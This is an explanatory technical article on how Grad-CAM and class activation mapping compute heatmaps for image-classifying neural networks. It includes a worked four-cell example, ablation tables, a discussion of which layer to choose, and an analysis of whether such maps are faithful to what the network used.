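# Grad-CAM and the limits of explaining a neural network from one layer

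## What a heatmap explanation is, and three questions it may be asked to answer

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of an image support a neural network's answer about that image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, long the standard kind of network in computer vision. Its output is a heatmap, a grid of importance values coloured and laid over the image. Given a photograph and the label "tiger cat", the method returns the photograph with a warm-coloured patch on it.

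Heatmaps are a form of feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction into contributions from its input features. They distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. Someone looking at a heatmap may well want interpretability, but the heatmap provides an attribution.

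### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has fifty. Its first layer holds 64 filters, each a small block of numbers (its weights) that covers a patch of 7×7 pixels. At each patch, the network multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the image. For a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, the sums form a grid of 112×112 numbers. This grid is called a feature map, or channel, and each position in it is a cell. A layer produces one feature map per filter (XAI Tutorials, *Introduction to Grad-CAM*), so the first layer of ResNet-50 produces 64.

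The sums then pass through ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Each later layer repeats the operation on the feature maps of the layer before it. The grids shrink from 112×112 to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 2,048. A 7×7 map has only 49 cells, so each one stands for a block of 32×32 pixels in the photograph.

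Pixels outside that 32×32 patch can also affect the cell. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. This grows with depth, because each cell is computed from several neighbours in the layer before and depends on every pixel they depend on. With plain stacked 3×3 filters, a cell depends on 3×3 pixels after one layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three, and the field grows faster wherever the grids shrink. By the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field is, in principle, wider than the image.

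Training determines what the filters detect by adjusting the weights until the network's answers are good. Early layers usually react to edges and angles and deeper ones to more complex shapes, a pattern that Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) treat as well known in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*. XAI Tutorials also include textures among the early features, and Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to respond to things like object parts. On a photograph of a tiger cat, an early filter might give high values along the border of every dark stripe, and a late one might give high values in the few cells around a pointed ear.

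At the end, the network has to reduce a stack of feature maps to one number per class. ResNet-50 first applies global average pooling, which replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with the average of its cells. Averaging discards position, so a strong response in the top left corner gives the same result as an equal one in the bottom right. A final layer then computes each class's score, also called the logit, as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages. VGG-16, an older network on which Selvaraju and colleagues ran many of their tests, instead feeds its last convolutional grid, which is 14×14, into fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before.

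One more function, softmax, turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities that sum to one. Selvaraju and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey both explain the score before softmax. The choice matters because a fall in another class's score can raise the probability of "tiger cat" even if the score for "tiger cat" stays the same.

The gradient of the class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. If the gradient at some cell is 0.5, raising the cell's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. If the gradient is negative, the same increase lowers the score. Backpropagation, a procedure also used in training, computes these rates for all the cells of a layer in one backward pass from the score. The rates hold only for small changes around the current image.

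### Reading a heatmap, and grading one

A coarse grid from deep inside the network can be turned into a heatmap because convolution preserves layout, with each cell drawing on a neighbourhood of cells in the previous layer. Importance values on the feature maps can therefore be scaled up to the image, as *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) explains. Grad-CAM uses this to produce a one-layer map. It weights the feature maps of one chosen layer by their gradients, adds them together and stretches the result over the photograph.

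Other methods carry the calculation all the way back to the input and give each pixel its own value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring of such maps, with red for features that raise the class score and blue for features that lower it. This convention is not universal, so the caption is worth checking. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks support for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the neighbouring panels, which show how the score changes when patches of the image are covered.

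A heatmap can be good in two different ways. Localisation is how well it matches the object that a person has outlined. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network used, whether or not that was the object. If a network recognised tiger cats by the carpets they lie on, a faithful map would mark the carpet, and its localisation would be very poor.

Researchers often report localisation, the overlap between a heatmap and a human-drawn outline, because it is easy to compute. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) object in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a heatmap is meant to give the reason for a classification, which overlap does not measure. Faithfulness is harder to define precisely. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned, but concede that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the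 model, which nobody could read.

This difference appeared in real data when Bertolini and colleagues trained a network to detect necrosis (dead tissue) in microscope slides of rat liver. The training labels recorded only whether a slide contained a lesion, not where it was. Pathologists had outlined the dead areas on the test slides by hand, and on average only 40 to 50% of the area the heatmaps highlighted fell inside the outlines. Much of the rest lay just outside, because the heatmaps tended to follow the border between healthy and dead tissue. The researchers think the network had learned to detect the change in tissue, which is enough to label a slide correctly. If they are right, a map that filled the outlines would have located the lesion better but shown less accurately what the network detected. Overlap scores alone cannot confirm their explanation, because a poor attribution method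 could also produce maps that follow the border.

### Three questions about one photograph

The photograph that opens the Grad-CAM paper shows a cat and a dog. ImageNet, the labelled image collection on which these networks usually train, has a class for each, "tiger cat" and "boxer". VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a lower one. The network computes a score for every class, though, and one can ask for an explanation of any of them. Suppose we want to explain the score for "tiger cat".

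The answer to *Where in this photograph is the evidence?* is a region of the image. That region should be class-discriminative, meaning that it marks only the evidence for the class in question and moves when someone asks about "boxer" instead. Guided backpropagation, a technique that sends a modified gradient back to the pixels, produces sharp, detailed pictures, but Selvaraju and colleagues found its pictures for the cat and the dog nearly identical. Even class-discriminative maps indicate only which pixels are influential, not what those pixels represent, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out. A marked patch on the cat's flank could reflect stripes, fur colour or body shape.

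*How did the whole network get from these pixels to this score?* The answer has to cover every layer, so highlighting a region is not enough. It must include several things: which edges contributed, how the middle layers processed them, and how much came from the constant terms (biases) that each layer adds to its sums. An account of one prediction that covers all of this is a whole-network explanation. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) attempt something like this by assigning importance both to the input pixels and to the individual units inside the network. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) write that Grad-CAM takes gradients at one target layer, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap, FullGrad, takes them through all the layers and so gives a fuller picture of how the entire network processes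 the input.

*What counts as a tiger cat for this model in general?* Perhaps stripes are enough, whatever animal has them, or perhaps a sofa in the background raises the score. An answer to this question is a model-level explanation, and it has to hold for photographs that nobody has tried yet. The cat and dog picture is at most one data point towards it. Instead of using photographs, one approach synthesises an image that makes a chosen unit of the network respond as strongly as possible. Selvaraju and colleagues distinguish such methods from their own because those methods visualise a model overall and not its predictions for specific images.

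The "where" and "how" questions concern one prediction, while the "in general" question concerns the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) says that an attribution describes the model if it depends only on the model, and describes a prediction if it also depends on the input. So an explanation that changes when the photograph is replaced describes a prediction, not the network alone.

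Going from "where" to "how" means examining all the layers instead of one, while going from "how" to "in general" means examining the model's behaviour on all images instead of one. Neither step accomplishes the other. A complete trace of the cat and dog photograph through all fifty layers of a ResNet would not show what the network does with a tiger cat in snow. A researcher could also establish, over thousands of photographs, that scores for "tiger cat" drop sharply when the stripes are gone, without learning which layers are responsible.

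### The trouble with "global"

Papers use "global" to mean different things, which will confuse a reader who moves between them. For example, Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. Sarpong and Commey's survey treats it as a local method, while Ancona and colleagues call it global, even though they don't disagree about how it works.

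"Local" and "global" most often refer to an explanation's scope. Mumuni and Mumuni call an explanation global if it gives insight into a model's general behaviour and local if it explains an individual prediction. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly defines a local explanation as one that is valid in the neighbourhood of some given inputs and a global explanation as one that is valid over the complete input space. By this standard, every heatmap of a single photograph is local, even if it draws on every layer.

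Ancona and colleagues instead call an attribution local if it describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and global if it describes each feature's effect relative to a baseline (a reference input, often all zeros). In their example, capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The local attributions are the rates, 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. If someone puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the investments' contributions relative to investing nothing are 1,050 and 500, so the first ranks higher. Unlike the rates, these contributions add up to the total, 1,550. Srinivas and Fleuret use this property, called completeness, as their notion of global importance. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise reserves "global" for attributions that account for the change in the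 output, and warns that another paper uses the word differently.

The loosest use of "global" refers to depth in the network. Bertolini and colleagues compute a map at every fifth convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 and add the maps together. They write that a map for each layer gives a more complete picture of what "the whole neural network has learnt", and they describe the contribution of the deeper layers as global explanations. A page later they call the finished maps local, because each belongs to a specific prediction. *Explainability methods*, a teaching lesson from Carpentries Incubator, goes further and uses only the last layer to interpret what "the model as a whole" is doing. In both cases, a phrase about the whole network can easily become a claim about everything the model has learned.

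It is safer to avoid the word "global", so from here on it appears only in "global average pooling", which means averaging over every cell of a feature map. A *whole-network explanation* is an account of one prediction through all the layers, and a *model-level explanation* is an account of what the model has learned across images. *Completeness* means that the parts of an explanation are enough to recover the class score, usually by adding up to it.

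## Computing a Grad-CAM map, step by step

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure. CAM is easier to understand because it needs no gradients, only a rearranged sum. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a way to find objects using a network trained only on image labels.

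### Class activation mapping

CAM requires the ending that ResNet-50 happens to have, global average pooling followed by a weighted sum. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j of the last convolutional layer. Let Z be the number of cells in each map, and wₖ the weight of map k in the score for "tiger cat". Leaving out the constant term, the network computes the score S as

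S = Σₖ wₖ · [(1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)]

The order of addition makes no difference to the total, so one can also add up the weighted maps at each cell first and average over the cells afterwards:

S = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. In ResNet-50 it has 49 cells, and each holds that position's positive or negative contribution to the score. The average of the 49 values is the score, apart from any constant term, which belongs to no cell. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, so in their notation the cells add up to the score. They set the constant term to zero because it hardly affected classification.

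Grad-CAM stretches the map to the size of the image for display. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Networks that end differently must be modified first. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from VGG and from AlexNet, an older and smaller network. They added a convolutional layer, global average pooling and a new classifier, then continued training on 1.3 million ImageNet images. VGG's top-1 classification error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers. The resulting explanation also applies to the modified network rather than the original one.

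### Replacing the weights with gradients

The original VGG-16 has no weight wₖ connecting a feature map directly to a class, because fully connected layers lie in between. Selvaraju and colleagues compute a substitute from the gradients, which exist for any network that backpropagation can train.

First, the program runs the photograph through the network (the forward pass) and stores the feature maps of one chosen layer. In VGG-16 this is usually the last convolutional layer, after its ReLU, and it produces 512 maps of 14×14 cells.

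For the backward pass, the user picks a class, and the program sets the starting signal to 1 for that class's score and 0 for all the others. Backpropagation carries the signal back to the chosen layer and stops there, which gives one gradient, ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), for every cell of every feature map.

The program then averages the gradients within each feature map to get a single channel weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

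This weight is the rate at which the score rises when a small increase is spread evenly over map k. Selvaraju and colleagues describe αₖ as a partial linearisation of the layers between the chosen layer and the output, because it treats those layers as one weighted sum.

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative cells set to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

L has the same coarse resolution as the feature maps. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph by setting each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells, with closer cells counting more. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM patch come from this step and carry no extra information.

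Before colouring the map, programs usually rescale it so that its highest value is 1. A map with a maximum of 0.01 then looks as red as one with a maximum of 10, so the colours don't show how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat and dog photograph imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and 6.5×10⁻¹⁷ to "tiger cat". The map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to tampering, which it is, but it also means that a vivid patch doesn't show that the network favours the class.

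S can be a class score or any other output with a gradient, such as the log probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question about the image. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

### A worked example on four cells

Suppose the chosen layer has two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. A₁ is 2 in the top-left cell and zero elsewhere, and A₂ is 3 in the bottom-right cell and zero elsewhere. The class score is four times the average of A₁ minus the average of A₂:

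S = 4 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 1.25

Raising any cell of A₁ by a small amount raises the average of A₁ by a quarter of that amount. The score rises by four times as much as the average, so every gradient in A₁ is 1. By the same reasoning, every gradient in A₂ is −0.25. Each channel's weight is the average of its gradients, which are all equal here, so α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −0.25.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 1·A₁ − 0.25·A₂ | After ReLU |
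|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |

The finished map keeps only the top-left cell, with value 2. Before the ReLU, the four cells add up to 1.25, which equals the score. Afterwards they add up to 2, so the standard map loses completeness even in this simple network. It also doesn't show that the bottom-right corner counted against the class.

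### Why Grad-CAM reduces to class activation mapping

The example network ends the way CAM requires, with weights w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1. Its class activation map is 8 in the top-left cell and −3 in the bottom-right, four times the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU. In every network with this kind of ending, the CAM values are Z times the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU, where Z is the number of cells.

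The proof is short. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give it in its cleanest form. In the formula for S, each value Aₖ(i, j) appears once, multiplied by wₖ/Z. Its gradient is therefore wₖ/Z, whatever the cell. The average of Z equal gradients is again wₖ/Z, so αₖ = wₖ/Z, and

Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) = M(i, j)/Z

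Rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 removes the factor 1/Z. Grad-CAM still differs from CAM as Zhou and colleagues defined it, which has no ReLU. If both the ReLU and the rescaling count as post-processing, as Draelos and Carin treat them, the two methods produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The backward pass is unnecessary at that layer because the gradients are the classifier's weights divided by a constant.

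Selvaraju and colleagues list the same localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for the top class and 49.34% for the top five. Zhou and colleagues had already published exactly these figures for CAM, using a different threshold for drawing boxes, so the later table may simply repeat them. That possibility makes the match weaker evidence that the two methods are equivalent, but the equivalence can be shown by algebra alone.

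In VGG-16 the gradients differ from cell to cell within a feature map, and averaging them is a real approximation. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, makes clear what it approximates. Cai treats each cell position as a player in a cooperative game whose payoff is the score. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing such a payoff, credits each player with its average contribution over all the groups of other players it could join. An exact calculation would have to try every subset of cells. Cai instead replaces the score by its first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation that the gradients provide. Adding a given cell then changes the score by the same amount whichever cells are already present, and that amount is its Shapley value:

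Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM uses this formula but replaces the cell's own gradient with the average gradient for its feature map. This changes nothing when the chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling. At other layers, it can make the map highlight places that the network did not use. Cai argues for averaging because gradients can be noisy or vanish, whereas the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image.

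### What happens when a step changes

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their design by changing one step at a time and measuring top-1 localisation error on ImageNet. For each image, they computed the map for the network's highest-scoring class, kept the parts above 15% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest remaining region. An image counts as an error if either the class or the box is wrong. Wrong classes account for much of the total error, since VGG-16 misclassifies 30.38% of the images.

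| Variant | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| No ReLU on the finished map | 74.98% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Guided ReLU in the backward pass | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution ReLU in the backward pass | 83.95% |

Removing the final ReLU made localization much worse. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and that maps which keep them sometimes highlight more than the target class. This can't fully explain the result, because a cut at 15% of the maximum excludes negative cells anyway. Rescaling is the likely cause. If a program rescales a map with negative cells so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, neutral cells rise above 0. In the four-cell example, the two neutral cells go from 0 to 0.27,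 which is above the threshold, and the box grows from one cell to the whole image.

Taking the maximum gradient in each feature map instead of the average made a difference of only 0.3 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is more sensitive to noise, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that. Using the maximum would have made no difference at the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, where the gradients within a feature map are equal.

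Zhou and colleagues also varied the pooling inside the network, which is a separate matter. They trained GoogLeNet with maximum pooling instead of average pooling and found similar classification error (35.6% against 35.0%) but slightly higher localisation error (57.8% against 56.4%). They argue that under maximum pooling only the strongest cell affects the score, so training does not reward the network for responding to the rest of the object.

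Absolute gradients lowered the error by about 1.5 points, but they can make evidence against a class look like support for it. In the four-cell example, taking absolute values changes α₂ to 0.25, and the bottom-right cell appears in the map as support with a value of 0.75, although it lowers the score. An ImageNet test can easily miss this problem. Most ImageNet images contain only one of the classes, so a map that marks evidence against the class seldom marks a different object.

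The last two rows of the table change how gradients pass back through the network's own ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through wherever the unit was active. The guided rule lets it through only if the gradient is also positive. The rule from deconvolution, an older visualisation technique, passes all positive gradients whether the unit was active or not. The guided rule slightly improved localisation but made the maps less class-discriminative, while the deconvolution rule made them far worse. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the deconvolution result that negative gradients carry important information. Sending gradients through inactive units seems the likelier cause of the 83.95%, because the guided rule also discards negative gradients and did not harm localisation.

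### Adding detail with Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to try to restore the detail that a coarse patch lacks. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture of the same image. The product is zero wherever the map is zero, so the dog disappears. The fine lines remain inside the patch, and for "tiger cat" they show stripes, pointed ears and eyes.

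Guided Grad-CAM helped people tell which class a visualisation depicted. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with exactly two labelled categories and asked 43 online workers which of the two a visualisation showed. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the improvement is real but modest.

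A separate test on image captions compared a map's average intensity inside the region a caption described with its average intensity outside. The ratio of inside to outside was 2.32 for guided backpropagation, 3.27 for Grad-CAM and 6.38 for the two multiplied together.

Neither result shows that the network used the fine lines. All the detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Draelos and Carin cite work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They also cite tests in which Guided Grad-CAM kept producing convincing pictures after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Plain Grad-CAM passed those tests. Stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM picture may therefore come from stripes in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

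### Showing evidence against a class

A smaller modification reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging, so every αₖ becomes −αₖ. The ReLU then keeps the cells that the standard map sets to zero. In the four-cell example, the result is 0.75 in the bottom-right cell and zero elsewhere. If the 3 in that cell of A₂ dropped to zero, the score would rise by 0.75, from 1.25 to 2.

Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, because removing the regions they highlight should make the network more confident in the class. The match in the example is exact only because the score is a weighted sum of the cells. In VGG-16, the gradients are accurate only for small changes, and deleting a dog from a photograph is a large change. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the idea with the cat and the dog but report no measurements of how removing the highlighted region changes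 the score.

### The preprint, the conference paper and the journal version

The Grad-CAM paper exists in several versions, which people cite interchangeably. The formulas for αₖ and L are the same in all of them. In the version presented at a computer vision conference in 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues write that αₖ equals wₖ for networks with the CAM ending, but by their own definitions the two differ by a factor of 1/Z. The earlier preprint includes this constant in the full proof in its appendix.

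Selvaraju and colleagues published a longer version online in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in October 2019 and updated the preprint that December. The updated text moves the proof and the negated gradients into the main description of the method and adds the GoogLeNet comparison. Selvaraju and colleagues also use the channel weights in a new way, picking the five feature maps with the highest αₖ and the five with the lowest and labeling them with names from a separate technique that matches units to visual concepts. For a photograph that the network classified as a bookstore, the highest-ranked names included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest-ranked included "sky" and "road".

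The 2019 text keeps the ablation figures from the earlier preprint but changes the notes around them. The preprint says the ablations used one crop per image and the main results used ten, which would explain why standard Grad-CAM scores 59.65% in the ablations and 56.51% on VGG-16 in the main results. The 2019 text says the ablations also used ten crops, which leaves the gap unexplained. Comparisons within the ablation table still hold as long as all its rows use the same setting. The 2019 text also drops the preprint's warning that absolute gradients give slightly worse-looking maps and that the ImageNet test does not fully capture class discrimination. Someone who reads only the 2019 text will therefore see that this variant has a lower error than standard Grad-CAM but find no reason to avoid it.

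### The method as code, and its free parameter

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
grad_cam(network, image, class, layer):
    run the network on the image
    A = feature maps of layer              # K maps of h × w cells
    S = score of class, before softmax
    G = gradient of S with respect to A    # same shape as A
    for each map k:
        alpha[k] = mean of G[k] over its cells
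    L = sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k]      # one h × w grid
    L = L with negative cells set to 0
    return L enlarged to the size of the image
```

Computing the map takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, from the score down to the chosen layer. Occlusion maps, which are made by covering patches of the image, need a forward pass for every patch. Some later methods related to Grad-CAM avoid gradients by testing each feature map separately, which takes one forward pass per map, or 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet-50. Cai notes that such methods typically take hundreds of times longer.

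Published implementations can produce different maps. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, applies the final ReLU only if the user asks for it, so its default output includes evidence against the class. A separate function enlarges the map. According to Captum's documentation, the result of *Guided GradCAM* is meaningful only if the input lines up spatially with the chosen layer, as an image does with a convolutional layer. The same condition applies to any enlarged map.

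The user's question determines the image and the class, but nothing in the formula determines the layer. Any convolutional layer has feature maps and gradients, so any of them will produce a heatmap. Captum and the package described in PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* both require the user to name a layer, and the latter lists common choices for well-known networks. For ResNet-50, it suggests the final block of convolutional layers. For VGG, it suggests the last item in the convolutional part, which in PyTorch's standard VGG-16 is a pooling layer with a 7×7 grid, not the 14×14 convolutional layer that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Two people can therefore run "Grad-CAM on VGG-16" on the same photograph and get maps with 49 and 196 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance recognising objects with keeping track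 of where they are.

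## Why the last convolutional layer locates objects well

Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best balance between recognizing objects and locating them, because it is the deepest layer whose features still have positions. A map from this layer can separate a cat from a dog, while a map from an early layer mostly separates edges from plain surfaces. The fully connected layers of VGG-16 are deeper, but their values have no positions and so cannot form a map.

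Grad-CAM's formula also works better with late layers, because all the cells of a feature map share one weight. Suppose an early filter responds to edges and gives the value 1 at ten cells along the cat's outline and ten along the dog's. Let the gradient of the "tiger cat" score be 0.2 at the cat's cells, −0.2 at the dog's and zero elsewhere. The average gradient is zero, so this feature map adds nothing to the heatmap, although the cat's outline supported the class. If the gradient at the cat's cells were slightly larger, the weight would be positive and the feature map would add equally to the heatmap at both animals. A late filter that responds to pointed ears has values near zero on the dog, so sharing one weight does much less harm.

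### Moving the map to earlier layers

To check their expectation, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Localisation got steadily worse towards the shallow layers. They attributed this to small receptive fields, which limit shallow layers to local features that mainly serve the next layer. They judged the maps by eye, so they showed the trend without measuring its size.

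Grad-CAM was also tested on a ResNet with 200 layers. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to the feature maps it receives and passes on the sum, so neighbouring blocks tend to hold similar feature maps. The blocks are grouped into sets, and between sets the network shrinks the grid and changes the number of feature maps. Grad-CAM found the cat and the dog at the last convolutional layer and at the other blocks of the last set, but it failed in earlier sets, which have finer grids. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. In a question-answering model built on a 200-layer ResNet, the Grad-CAM maps changed little between most adjacent layers and much more where the dimensions changed. For a ResNet, then, choosing a layer in the last set seems to matter more than choosing the very last layer.

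GoogLeNet normally ends in a 7×7 grid. Zhou and colleagues removed its final layers so that it ended in a 14×14 grid, added one new convolutional layer and continued training. Classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but top-1 localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%. They believe the coarse grid had limited the original network. Depth improves the features but usually reduces resolution, so the last layer is a compromise, and how well it works depends partly on the size of the object.

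### How labels alone produce locations

The last convolutional layer carries information about location even though the training labels only name what is in the picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) offers an explanation for networks like ResNet-50, which average their last grid and then apply a linear classifier. As in the derivation of CAM, classifying each cell and then averaging the results would give the same output. Training the network therefore amounts to training a classifier of cells without labels for the cells. This is called multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items and the learner must infer which items account for it. Cells showing carpet appear under many labels, whereas cells showing a cat's ear appear mostly under cat labels, so training can reduce the error by giving the ear cells high cat scores.

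Karjauv tested this on artificial images. Each contained three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20, and its label named only one of them, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on 500,000 such images predicted the labelled symbol about 26% of the time. That is close to the best possible result, because guessing among the three, four or five visible symbols is right 26.1% of the time on average. Yet the network had learned from these labels where each symbol was. When Karjauv applied the classifier cell by cell, its top answer was a symbol present in the cell for 94% of the cells that contained one.

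This only works if objects are better clues than their surroundings. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, also treat class activation mapping as a classifier of patches, and they prove a limit on it. Their example is a collection of duck photographs in which water is more common than visible feet. Define

α = p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water)

where p(duck | feet) is the probability that a photograph has the label "duck", given a patch that shows duck's feet. If α is below 1, a patch of water is stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch of feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then includes the water as well. This holds even for a learner that knows all the probabilities exactly. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks, which lowers p(duck | water). ImageNet may suit heatmaps well for a similar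 reason: it has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a lawn is little help in telling them apart.

The cell-by-cell account is exact only when the classifier after the averaging is linear. Karjauv also trained a ResNet-18 with a three-layer classifier at the end. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells where the correct class ranked first fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the larger classifier may use combinations of features that come together only after pooling, such as an ear from one cell and a tail from another. Similar combinations may matter in VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers after its last grid. Grad-CAM does not classify cells one at a time, so these figures don't measure how much worse it locates objects when the classifier is nonlinear.

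Even with a linear classifier, the evidence rarely covers the whole object. In a standard ResNet-50, the correct class ranked first in at least one cell of the object's box in 94.3% of ImageNet validation images, but in only 33.7% of all cells inside the boxes. Some of the remaining cells hold background, because a rectangular box includes some of the area around the object. A classifier can also recognize an object without its less distinctive parts. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a segmentation network, one result outlined two people's faces and left out their clothes.

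### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ImageNet challenge score for the main localisation test, as they had for the variants of Grad-CAM. A box is right if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The comparison included CAM on the modified VGG-16, plain gradients at the pixels, and c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities back through the network from the chosen class.

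| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error | Correct boxes when the top class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 62.5% |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 64.3% |
| Pixel gradients, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% | 55.8% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% | 41.8% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Grad-CAM got both class and box right for 43.49% of images, and VGG-16 got the class right for 69.62%, so the box was right in 62.5% of the images where the class was right. CAM did slightly better on that measure. Grad-CAM led by 0.69 points at top-1 because VGG-16 classifies better than its modified version, and CAM led at top-5. The table is therefore poor evidence that Grad-CAM's maps find objects better than CAM's, though Grad-CAM is still useful because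 it needs no modified network. Choe and colleagues also object to the challenge score because it mixes classification with localisation. They give every method the true class and score only the box.

In the pointing game, a method receives the name of an object in the photograph and scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on that object. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that this test never penalises a map for marking something when the named object is absent. In their version, each method produced maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes. A method could reject a class if the map's maximum fell below a threshold, and a correct rejection also counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet trained further on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The rejection rule needs the map's original values, so it doesn't work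 on a map that has been rescaled to a maximum of 1.

Neither test shows whether the network used the marked places, so Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps of 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL 2007 collection. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all places in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
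|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

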